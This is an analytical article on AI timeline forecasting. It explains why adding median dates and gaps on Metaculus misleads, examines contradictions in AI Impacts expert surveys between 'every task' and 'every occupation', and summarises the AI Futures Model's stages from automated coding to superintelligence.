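| Limit on the oracle's median | Weak AGI date used | Gap used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not before | Median, 27 Sep 2027 | Shortest possible, 0 | 27 Sep 2027 |
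| Not before | Lower quartile, 9 Apr 2026 | Lower quartile, 5.02 months | about 9 Sep 2026 |
| Not before | Earliest possible, 28 Oct 2025 | Median, 22.4 months | about 9 Sep 2027 |
| Not after | Upper quartile, May 2031 | Upper quartile, 159 months | about Aug 2044 |

The latest of the lower limits is 27 September 2027, which follows from the order constraint alone. The only useful upper limit is August 2044, because the others depend on the latest possible date or the longest possible gap, and the crowd set no maximum for either. The six published numbers are therefore compatible with any median between September 2027 and August 2044, a range of almost 17 years.

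For the oracle's median arrival date to be as early as September 2027, the oracle would have to follow quickly in nearly every future with an early weak AGI. For example, weak AGI could arrive by April 2026 in a quarter of futures, with the oracle following 5 to 17 months later. In another quarter, weak AGI could arrive between April 2026 and September 2027, with gaps short enough for the oracle to arrive by September 2027 too. All the gaps longer than the median gap would then be in futures where weak AGI came later.

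The median could be as late as August 2044 only if the long delays fell in different futures. Weak AGI could be extremely late in a quarter of futures, and the gap extremely long in another quarter. In a third quarter, both would be close to their upper quartiles, with weak AGI arriving around May 2031 and the oracle 13 years later.

Adding the medians gives August 2029, but the chance of an oracle before then could be anywhere from zero to just under 75%. It could be zero if every early weak AGI has a long gap and every short gap follows a late weak AGI. The upper limit comes from arranging the early dates and short gaps as favorably as possible. So it would be wrong to report August 2029 as the date by which the crowd gives the oracle a 50% chance.

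The extreme cases require oddly shaped forecasts, with probability concentrated at particular dates. For smoother forecasts, we can draw both the time to weak AGI and the gap as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, stretching each side separately to match the quartiles. This is only one plausible way to fill in the curves, but it shows how much the result depends on how dates are paired with gaps.

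| How the gap depends on the weak AGI date | Median for the oracle |
|---|---|
| The later weak AGI comes, the longer the gap | August 2029 |
| Independent | about the start of 2033 |
| The later weak AGI comes, the shorter the gap | about the end of 2033 |
| Any dependence at all | September 2027 to early 2041 |

The first and third rows assume that the date determines the gap exactly. If the date and the gap are independent, the median of their sum is more than three years later than the sum of their medians. Knowing the complete curves lowers the upper limit only from 2044 to 2041, so most of the range comes from not knowing how the gap depends on the date.

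### Other forecasts of a date and a gap

The range is similarly wide for the superintelligent AI question, and also within a single person's forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median gap between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is 4 years, with quartiles of 1 and 10 years. He also considers a stronger superintelligence, which could advance technology by a century in one year if it had its own labs and factories. His median gap between AGI and this stronger AI is 10 years, with quartiles of 2 and 50 years.

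| Forecast | Sum of the medians | Earliest possible median | Latest possible median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, superintelligent AI, late October 2025 | June 2030 | July 2028 | August 2042 |
| Metaculus, superintelligent AI, mid-2026 | January 2030 | late 2028 | August 2039 |
| Alexander, smarter than top geniuses | 2038 | 2034 | 2055 |
| Alexander, stronger superintelligence | 2044 | 2036 | 2095 |

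For both Metaculus forecasts and Alexander's stronger superintelligence, the lower limit is the forecast date plus the median gap. In October 2025, the median gap was 32.8 months, which gives a lower limit of July 2028, well after the median for weak AGI. Metaculus's gap of 28.1 months, counted from mid-2026, gives late 2028.

This kind of lower limit is a little less secure than the limit for the oracle, because it assumes that weak AGI hasn't arrived yet. According to Metaculus, a question about when something will happen resolves to the date the criteria were met, even if the site only decides this later, so a qualifying weak AGI might turn out to have existed before the day of the forecast. The crowd's curve can also include dates that have already passed, and in mid-2025 it still had 0.1% of its probability before March 2020. The limit of 27 September 2027 for the oracle holds anyway,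 because it requires only that the gap isn't negative.

Alexander also infers from two medians that in most futures, smarter-than-genius AI arrives before ordinary AGI has finished spreading through the economy. His median is 4 years for the gap to smarter-than-genius AI and 10 years for the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He may well believe the conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the medians. He gives a 75% chance that smarter-than-genius AI takes less than 10 years and a 50% chance that diffusion takes at least 10. The chance that both are true is at least 75% + 50% − 100% = 25%, and his published numbers establish no more than that. Concluding that it happens in most futures requires knowing how the two gaps are related.

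### When a third median is a real contradiction

Suppose a forecaster publishes medians for the date of weak AGI, the gap and the date of superintelligence. The superintelligence median contradicts the other two only if it is before the weak AGI median, or before the earliest possible date for weak AGI plus the median gap. For example, if the median for weak AGI is 2030 and the median gap is three years, a superintelligence median of 2029 would be a contradiction, but 2031 and 2045 would both be possible.

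The three medians set no upper limit. Weak AGI could come extremely late with a short gap in half of the possible futures, and early with an extremely long gap in the other half, so the median for superintelligence could be arbitrarily late. Finding an upper limit requires later quantiles, such as the upper quartiles. A forecaster who accepts the October 2025 distributions for weak AGI and the gap could consistently give the oracle a median of 2040, but not 2046.

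An exact match also doesn't prove that the forecasts are fully consistent. If a forecaster's median is 2030 for weak AGI, three years for the gap and 2033 for superintelligence, the forecaster may have thought carefully about how the two dates relate or may simply have added the medians. The full forecasts could still contradict each other at other quantiles.

### Numbers that would narrow the range

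A direct forecast of the later date would be the most useful addition, since nobody would have to derive its median from the earlier date and the gap. Someone who wants to keep the date-and-gap format can instead ask how the gap changes with the earlier date. Metaculus already splits forecasts of existential risk from AGI by arrival date. In October 2025, the page by casens showed a crowd figure of 40% for AGI arriving between 2025 and 2029 and 29% for the 2030s, based on 104 forecasters. Metaculus could similarly ask for the median and quartiles of the gap for each arrival period.

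Metaculus also has conditional pairs, which ask for the chance of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. They work only with yes-or-no questions, so the forecaster has to choose particular years. Suppose the chance of weak AGI by the end of 2028 is 60%. If it does arrive by then, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 is 70%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. The overall chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 is then

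0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%.

The median is the end of 2031, and we didn't have to assume independence to get it. Other pairs of years would give other points on the curve. Metaculus annuls the half of a conditional pair whose condition turns out false, so it scores forecasters only on the other half.

Such conditional forecasts are scarce on prediction markets, where the organizers must refund everyone if the condition isn't met. But several companies' AI forecasters will answer conditional questions on request, according to a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at these questions than the best human forecasters.

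## Apparent contradictions on Metaculus and in surveys of AI researchers

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the Metaculus median for weak AGI, 14 April 2026, with the median for general AI, 26 January 2031, about 57 months later. The median for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 25.8 months. Adding that to the weak AGI date gives June 2028 for superintelligence, more than two and a half years before the general AI median.

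The gap question ends at superintelligence, although the post treats it as ending at the general AI milestone. This makes the mismatch more puzzling. Superintelligence has a more demanding definition and should take longer to reach, yet the crowd gave a shorter time for it than for general AI.

Later figures repeat the pattern.

| Figures from | Weak AGI | General AI | Months between them | Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | Weak AGI date plus that gap |
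|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong post | 14 Apr 2026 | 26 Jan 2031 | 57 | 25.8 | Jun 2028 |
| Late October 2025 | 27 Sep 2027 | Jun 2033 | 69 | 32.6 | Jun 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 | 52 | 34.5 | Feb 2031 |
| Mid-2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 8 Nov 2030 | 38 | 28.1 | Jan 2030 |

The mid-2026 figures all appeared on one Metaculus page, so the discrepancy can't come from comparing figures from different days. It had shrunk to ten months by then, from three years in October 2025, mainly because the general AI median moved 31 months earlier. But the superintelligence forecast is too early in every row. Carelessness would presumably sometimes make it too late, so a good explanation has to account for the direction of the discrepancy as well as its size.

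### How much the adding of medians explains

If the date of weak AGI and the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence are independent, adding their medians usually gives a date earlier than the true median for superintelligence. The forecasts differ in this direction, and the three medians on their own don't contradict each other.

The quartiles allow a stricter test. If general AI can't come after superintelligence, then by every date it must be at least as likely to have arrived as superintelligence. The table below checks this at the quartiles and median of the general AI forecast. The last two columns are approximate because they use bell curves on a logarithmic scale to fill in the weak AGI and gap forecasts, as the previous section did for the oracle.

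| By this date | General AI | Superintelligence, if date and gap are independent | Superintelligence, if later dates bring longer gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *October 2025 forecasts* | | | |
| 13 Oct 2028 | 25% | 25% | 41% |
| Jun 2033 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Jun 2045 | 75% | 74% | 78% |
| *Mid-2026 forecasts* | | | |
| 26 Mar 2028 | 25% | 20% | 36% |
| 8 Nov 2030 | 50% | 43% | 54% |
| Oct 2036 | 75% | 66% | 71% |

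If the date and the gap are independent, the mid-2026 forecasts are consistent at all three dates. The superintelligence median is then about early 2032, more than a year after the general AI median, so independence is enough to resolve the apparent contradiction.

The October 2025 forecasts only just pass. The two curves almost coincide, so anyone who accepts both these forecasts and independence must believe that superintelligence follows general AI almost immediately. That view is coherent but strong, and probably few of the forecasters meant to express it.

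If the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence is longer when weak AGI arrives later, both sets of forecasts contain a real contradiction. It is largest at the early dates, where the probability of superintelligence is 16 percentage points too high in the October 2025 forecasts and 11 points too high in the mid-2026 forecasts. The arithmetic of medians can explain the whole discrepancy in the mid-2026 forecasts, but whether it does depends on how forecasters think the gap varies with the date of weak AGI, which Metaculus hasn't asked them.

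### Different people

A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that people with different ideas about AI might be answering the different questions. This is possible, since only 357 people had forecast the gap by mid-2026, far fewer than had forecast either date. Those 357 may be unusually bullish about superintelligence, but nobody has published a comparison of the two groups' views.

Two other surveys suggest that such an effect could be large. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the participants in a forecasting survey expected the same milestone by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Most of those participants had some experience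 in AI, usually five years or less. The two medians are twelve years apart, so differences in who answers can account for more than the ten months that need explaining on Metaculus.

Forecasts can also contradict each other when people who disagree answer different questions, even if each person's own forecasts are consistent. Suppose Ana expects weak AGI in 2027, general AI in 2033 and superintelligence in 2034, and answers only the two date questions. Ben expects weak AGI in 2027 and both later milestones in 2029, and answers only the question about the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. The site would then show weak AGI in 2027, general AI in 2033 and a gap of two years, which implies superintelligence in 2029, four years before general AI.

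If everyone answered every question and had the same weight on each, the averaged forecasts could contradict each other only if at least one person's forecasts did. This is because the average of several forecasts that keep the milestones in order also keeps them in order. Most forecasters on Metaculus skip the gap question, so we can't tell from the published figures whether any individual is incoherent.

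### Robots and announcements

Under the written criteria, robotics requirements don't explain how superintelligence could come before general AI. General AI must be able to assemble a model car, but the gap question's superintelligence must be able to play professional sport, which takes more physical skill. Superintelligence could come first if it didn't need robotics, as when people imagine it as a disembodied genius.

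It could still be right about what forecasters have in mind, since people easily lose track of whether a milestone includes physical work. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* and Epoch AI seem to describe the same 2025 forecasting survey, and both give a median of 2030. The former defines the milestone as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, while Epoch AI quotes a definition covering every task and notes that this seems to include robotics. If people who write about a survey can describe its milestone in two ways, some people who answer a Metaculus question probably also forecast their own idea of superintelligence. The LessWrong author's mistake about the endpoint also suggests this. But these are only hints, and finding out would require asking the forecasters what they assumed.

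The questions also differ in whether a system must be tested and announced. The weak AGI and general AI questions ask when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", while the gap question asks when superintelligence is "created". A company could create a general AI, and even a superintelligence, well before anyone ran the robotics test and announced the result. The date recorded for general AI would then be later than the date it was created, which is the one that matters for the order of general AI and superintelligence.

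For this to explain the mid-2026 figures without the arithmetic of medians, general AI would have to be announced about ten months after its creation, if the gap is counted from the date the weak AGI question resolves. If the gap is counted from the creation of weak AGI instead, the delay for general AI would have to be ten months longer than the delay for weak AGI, because equal delays cancel out. A ten-month delay is plausible for a test with a robot and a model Ferrari. The October 2025 figures would need a three-year delay, which is hard to imagine, especially for a milestone that many companies would be eager to announce.

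### Old forecasts and weak rewards

Commenters on the LessWrong post offer two less flattering explanations. One is that people forget to update their forecasts. Old forecasts still carry some weight, so a question that attracts few updates can lag behind the others. The gap question gained only 25 forecasters between October 2025 and mid-2026. The general AI median fell sharply over the same months. It could have fallen because many people revised outdated forecasts that put general AI too late, but new information about general AI would explain the fall equally well. We can't tell which is right without the ages of the individual forecasts.

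The other explanation is that forecasters have little reason to fix the problem. The gap question closes in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200, according to casens's question page. The commenter wrote that the site's traders hadn't exploited arbitrage opportunities, but Metaculus has no trading. These weak rewards help to explain how a discrepancy could persist after people had pointed it out, but not why it arose or why superintelligence always comes out too early.

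The arithmetic of medians is the only one of these explanations whose effect is in the right direction and of a size that can be calculated from published figures. Differences between the groups of forecasters seem the most likely additional cause. The Metaculus medians are therefore poor evidence of incoherence, though the October 2025 quartiles leave so little room for consistent forecasts that some probably did conflict.

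### Every task and every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers contain a contradiction that is much harder to explain away. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2023 survey in detail. In October 2023, 15% of the researchers contacted took part, giving a sample of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. To keep people with strong opinions from dominating the sample, the team paid participants and told them little about the subject in advance.

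The team described human-level performance in two ways and gave each description to a different group. One group of 1,714 participants forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The team told both groups to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider when automation would be feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

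Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. Full automation of labor should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, but in every survey the researchers forecast it decades later.

| Survey year | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
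| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The pattern began with the 352 researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), who gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years. The newest figures come from a survey conducted in December 2024, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses, and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The team still didn't know why the two dates were so far apart.

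Unlike on Metaculus, there is no gap to add here, so the two curves can be compared directly, and no assumption about dependence can make the forecasts consistent. The curves are in the wrong order at the 20% and 80% levels as well as at the median. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data. With the original team's method, HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, while full automation reaches the same levels in 2051, 2110 and 2843. (The published median for full automation was 2116; the small difference comes from the recalculation.) The forecasts therefore give full automation a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI more than 50%, a violation of over 30 percentage points.

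The definition of HLMI covers "every task", which includes deciding what to do next and fitting the pieces of a job together, because human workers do these tasks too. The need for this coordination therefore doesn't make a job more than a collection of tasks.

### What could explain it

The way the team averaged the answers doesn't explain the gap. When simply asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median researcher said 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation, according to Adamczewski. Differences between the two groups are also an unlikely cause. The team assigned questions at random and both groups were large, so their views about AI should have been much the same on average.

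Grace and colleagues mention two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This could make HLMI seem closer, but it could explain the whole gap only if researchers were very pessimistic about the future. If HLMI has a 50% chance by about 2050 without a disruption, and full automation has only a 20% chance by then overall, the chance of avoiding a disruption can be at most 40%, because 40% of 50% is 20%. The average researcher would have to think there is at least a 60% chance that something will seriously disrupt science within three decades.

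The other difference is the order of the questions. Before forecasting full automation, researchers forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well give a later date for automating all jobs. HLMI also includes that job's tasks, but the HLMI question doesn't remind people of it. This explanation seems the more plausible of the two, though the published results can't confirm it. A survey could test it by giving half of the participants the full automation question first.

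A 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discussed the discrepancy under the heading "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL" (FAOL is full automation of labor). The 2025 journal version changed the heading to "Differences Between HLMI and FAOL". The new heading is safer because it allows that researchers may have seen the two milestones as different events.

The 2023 survey asked researchers to forecast HLMI using the phrase "every task", so their forecasts contradicted the answers about occupations. Some accounts remove this contradiction by changing the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes HLMI in the survey as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Under that definition, a later date for full automation would be consistent, since "most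 professions" is a lower bar than "all occupations".

Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported its date for HLMI or for full automation. Six of them gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. So a reader usually learns that AI researchers expect human-level AI around 2047, but not that another group in the same survey in effect put it in the next century.

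### Asking for years or for probabilities

The survey also varied the form of the question. Half of the participants got fixed probabilities and supplied the years, such as the number of years until HLMI has a 50% chance, while the other half got fixed years and supplied the probabilities. Both sets of answers describe how the probability of HLMI grows over time, so on average they should give the same curve. The table shows the median answers that Adamczewski found in the 2023 data.

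| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Researchers who supplied years typically gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Those who supplied probabilities typically gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, the 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was still real, because even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast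 of 37 years.

The same effect appears for more ordinary milestones. For the automation of retail sales work, the median answer among people who gave probabilities was 50% by 2043. Among those who gave years, about 85% put the 50% chance earlier than that. A difference in what the words mean probably doesn't explain this, because the milestone was the same for both groups.

Asking for years rather than probabilities changes the answers less than asking about tasks rather than occupations, and the two effects add up. Researchers asked for years about tasks typically give human-level AI a 50% chance within 20 years, while those asked for probabilities about occupations typically give it a 10% chance within 50 years. Someone could therefore support a particular view of AI timelines just by choosing the question.

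### Whether anyone contradicted themselves

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post that reproduces the survey's results, shows that some participants forecast HLMI and others full automation. Each participant also got only one form of question throughout. No participant could therefore give contradictory answers in either comparison, so these contradictions exist only between groups.

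These apparent contradictions are still a problem. Ana and Ben's contradiction arose because they disagreed with each other, but random assignment largely rules out that explanation here. The HLMI group would presumably have given dates decades later if they had been asked about occupations instead. Their opinions about human-level AI therefore depend on how the question is asked, which is a kind of incoherence within individuals, even though it can't be seen in any one person's actual answers. Adamczewski notes in passing that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree, and they seem to have a point about the date of full human-level AI.

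This is less surprising given that only 7.6% of participants said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. The rest may have formed an estimate on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. People with no expertise can be swayed much further. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they saw examples of the odds of unlikely events.

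Disagreement among researchers also matters, particularly about full automation. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, their estimates of the chance of full automation by 2080 or by 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%. The published date of 2116 is when the average of their probabilities reaches 50%, and many of them would consider it far too late or far too early. A few answers were so extreme that the mean time to a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70 years.

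The team also asked researchers how far their own areas of AI had come toward human level since they started working in them. Extending that progress at a constant rate gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years the group forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is only slight evidence that the earlier date is closer to what researchers otherwise believe, because progress in one's own area isn't the same as progress on every task, and the last tasks may be unusually hard.

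### What researchers expect after human-level AI

The same survey contains a linked forecast like those on Metaculus. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it is that AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years of it. The median answers were 10% and 60%. In 2016, they were 10% and 50%.

These answers are consistent with any date for HLMI, since they concern only the time after it. But they imply a much longer gap than the Metaculus crowd's forecast, which in mid-2026 gave superintelligence a 50% chance within 28 months of weak AGI and 75% within about ten years. The researchers give only 60% within 30 years, even though they start from a much more advanced AI, one that can already do every task better than human workers, which should make the gap shorter. The survey's phrase "vastly better" may explain part of the difference, as Metaculus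 requires only that the AI match the best humans. Even so, the two groups still seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve once it is very capable.

The researchers' other answers fit that reading. Grace and colleagues presented an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could speed up more than tenfold in less than five years. The median researcher thought there was an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. But when asked directly about a dramatic increase in the pace of technology, the median researcher gave only a 20% chance of it within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within 30 years. Someone could consistently give both sets of answers by expecting the acceleration to start slowly, or to take between two and five years.

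The choice of participants probably affects the forecast gap more than the first date. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development. They disagreed about what would happen once AI could develop AI by itself, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. AI Impacts recruits researchers for its survey through their publications, and the companies publish less than they used to. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks its 2024 sample probably includes too few company staff. If so, the survey's long gap may reflect the views of academics more than those of people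 at the companies building the most advanced AI.

### The same name for different milestones

An earlier survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, found a shorter wait between HLMI and superintelligence. The median respondent in 2012 and 2013 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050, and the experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical human, which is the easier definition that the 2026 review attached to the wrong survey. Because of this difference in definition, the similarity between these dates and later forecasts is weak evidence that expert opinion hardly changed over the following decade.

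Müller and Bostrom's sample was also unusual. Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the most cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reviews earlier surveys and reports that the AGI groups gave the earliest dates. An easier milestone and an enthusiastic sample would both make the dates earlier, so the matching dates in the 2040s from Müller and Bostrom's survey and the newest AI Impacts surveys don't show agreement. A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), defined HLMI differently again in some questions, as doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

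The most recent large survey of expert AGI forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree by then and, assuming they do, a median date of 2050.

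The institute summarizes this as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but that date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100. Combining the two medians gives an overall chance of about 80% × 50% = 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% at the date that has a 62.5% chance under the assumption, which lies somewhere between the experts' median of 2050 and their upper quartile of 2065. This calculation is rough, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. The 2050 date also isn't directly comparable with the AI Impacts date of 2042, which is an unconditional median forecast of a different milestone by different people.

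Under a looser definition, some researchers say AGI already exists. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. These answers don't contradict those of the institute's experts, whose definition requires AGI to outperform most professionals in every occupation and convince a majority of the panel.

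Cybernews asked the same researchers about superintelligence, defined as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across many fields, and 5.9% thought it already existed. Fewer researchers thought superintelligence existed than thought AGI did, as consistency requires. But some individuals could still think that superintelligence exists and AGI doesn't, and a quick check of the individual answers would show whether any do. To resolve the much larger contradiction between answers about tasks and occupations, AI Impacts would have to ask the same researchers both questions, show them their two answers side by side, and ask which one they want to change.

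## Whether an earlier first milestone means a shorter gap

The mid-2026 Metaculus forecasts are consistent if the date of weak AGI and the gap between it and superintelligence are independent, but they conflict if later dates bring longer gaps. We can't measure this dependence by collecting many pairs of dates and gaps, because the first weak AGI will arrive only once. Forecasters have to infer it from how they think AI progress works.

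The date of weak AGI and the gap between it and superintelligence could be related in two ways. An early weak AGI could be a sign that AI progress is fast in general, in which case superintelligence should follow quickly. The date could also affect the gap directly, for example because a later weak AGI would have more computing power available.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model is a detailed attempt to quantify such reasoning. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the model, had earlier helped write AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes the scenario's central feedback loop, in which more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In AI 2027, this loop takes AI from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

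The new model divides the process into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a project's human coders. The model starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%, measured by how long the task takes a person. The AI Futures Project extends the trend in time horizons and guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need. That horizon is hard to guess, and Kokotajlo wonders whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

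The model allows the trend's rate to change. Computing power, money and staff may grow more slowly, which would delay the Automated Coder, while AI's help with research would bring it forward. The time horizon may also grow faster than exponentially. An AI that outperforms people on software tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which exponential growth would never reach. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming exponential growth delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

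The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but someone still has to choose the experiments and learn from them, which takes research taste. The stage is short if AI already has good taste by the time it automates coding, or if its taste improves quickly after that. The length of the stage also depends on how much automated coding speeds up research as a whole. A company with unlimited programmers but a fixed number of chips would soon have more experiments ready than it could run.

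In the third stage, AI does all the research, and improvements in its research taste help it improve further. In some runs of the model, it takes only months to get from a Superhuman AI Researcher to artificial superintelligence (ASI). In others, this self-improvement dies down, and ASI arrives only after computing power increases. The group converts ability at AI research into general ability only very roughly, so the ASI date is less reliable than the coding date even if the rest of the model is right.

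### One history for all the dates

Nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters, so the group draws each one at random from a range of plausible values, runs the model, and repeats this many times. Each run gives a date for every milestone. For example, one run might put the Automated Coder in March 2031, the Superhuman AI Researcher in January 2032 and ASI in June 2033. The gap between the Automated Coder and ASI in that run is 27 months, which follows from the dates and doesn't need a separate forecast.

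A thousand equally likely runs form a joint distribution in which each run has a probability of 0.1%. The chance of ASI by 2035 is the share of runs that reach it by then. To find the typical gap after an early Automated Coder, one looks only at the gaps in runs where it arrives early. These forecasts are coherent because they all come from the same joint distribution, but they can still be wrong, since a mistake in one of the formulas affects every run.

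Lifland treats the model's results as a starting point. In the December 2025 version, Lifland's own forecast differed from the model's output, even though the model used Lifland's parameters.

| | Model's output | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, 50% chance by | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder, 90% chance by | 2062 | 2085 |
| ASI within one year of the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
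| ASI within three years of the Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |

Lifland also gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027. The later dates allow for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. The shorter gaps allow for AI that automates the design and production of chips, which the model leaves out, and for companies with vast amounts of AI labor choosing research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland thinks unknown mistakes probably make the model's gaps too short as well, but that the two reasons for shorter gaps outweigh this.

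Lifland adjusted the date and the gap separately, so the final numbers no longer come from a single list of histories. They are still coherent, but they don't determine how the gap depends on the date. Lifland gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2032. If one arrives by then, the chance of ASI within three years of its arrival could be anywhere from 20% to 100% and still be consistent with 60% overall. For an Automated Coder by mid-2027, which Lifland gives only a 10% chance, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

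### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

The length of the third stage depends heavily on a number called *b*. Suppose AI makes AI research twice as fast, then four times as fast, then eight times, and each doubling takes *b* times as long as the previous one. The doublings speed up if *b* is below 1 and slow down if it is above 1. The table shows the effect of *b* when the first doubling takes four months.

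| *b* | Time for 5 doublings (32 times as fast) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times as fast) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8 months | 8.0 months |
| 0.7 | 11 months | 13 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 30 months | 104 months |

If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *b* times as long as the one before, with *b* below 1, even an endless series of doublings takes *T*/(1 − *b*) months. With a *T* of 4 and a *b* of 0.7, the total is 13.3 months. Real AI would reach some limit before then, but the formula shows why people who disagree modestly about *b* can disagree so much about the gap.

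Two opposing effects determine *b*. After a doubling, research goes twice as fast, but the easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes more research. The model behind AI 2027 expressed this with a number *r*, which is higher when research pays off better:

*b* = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2.

Each doubling takes *b* = 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the one before, because it needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research and the research goes twice as fast. AI 2027's model used values of *r* that put *b* between 0.64 and 0.78, or roughly 0.7. In the new model's median case, the next doubling takes about 2.4 times as much research, so *b* is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

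The new model's runs vary widely around the median, with *b* below 1 in 38% of them and below 0.7 in 17%. The group attributes most of the change since AI 2027 to a lower estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. It based that estimate on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

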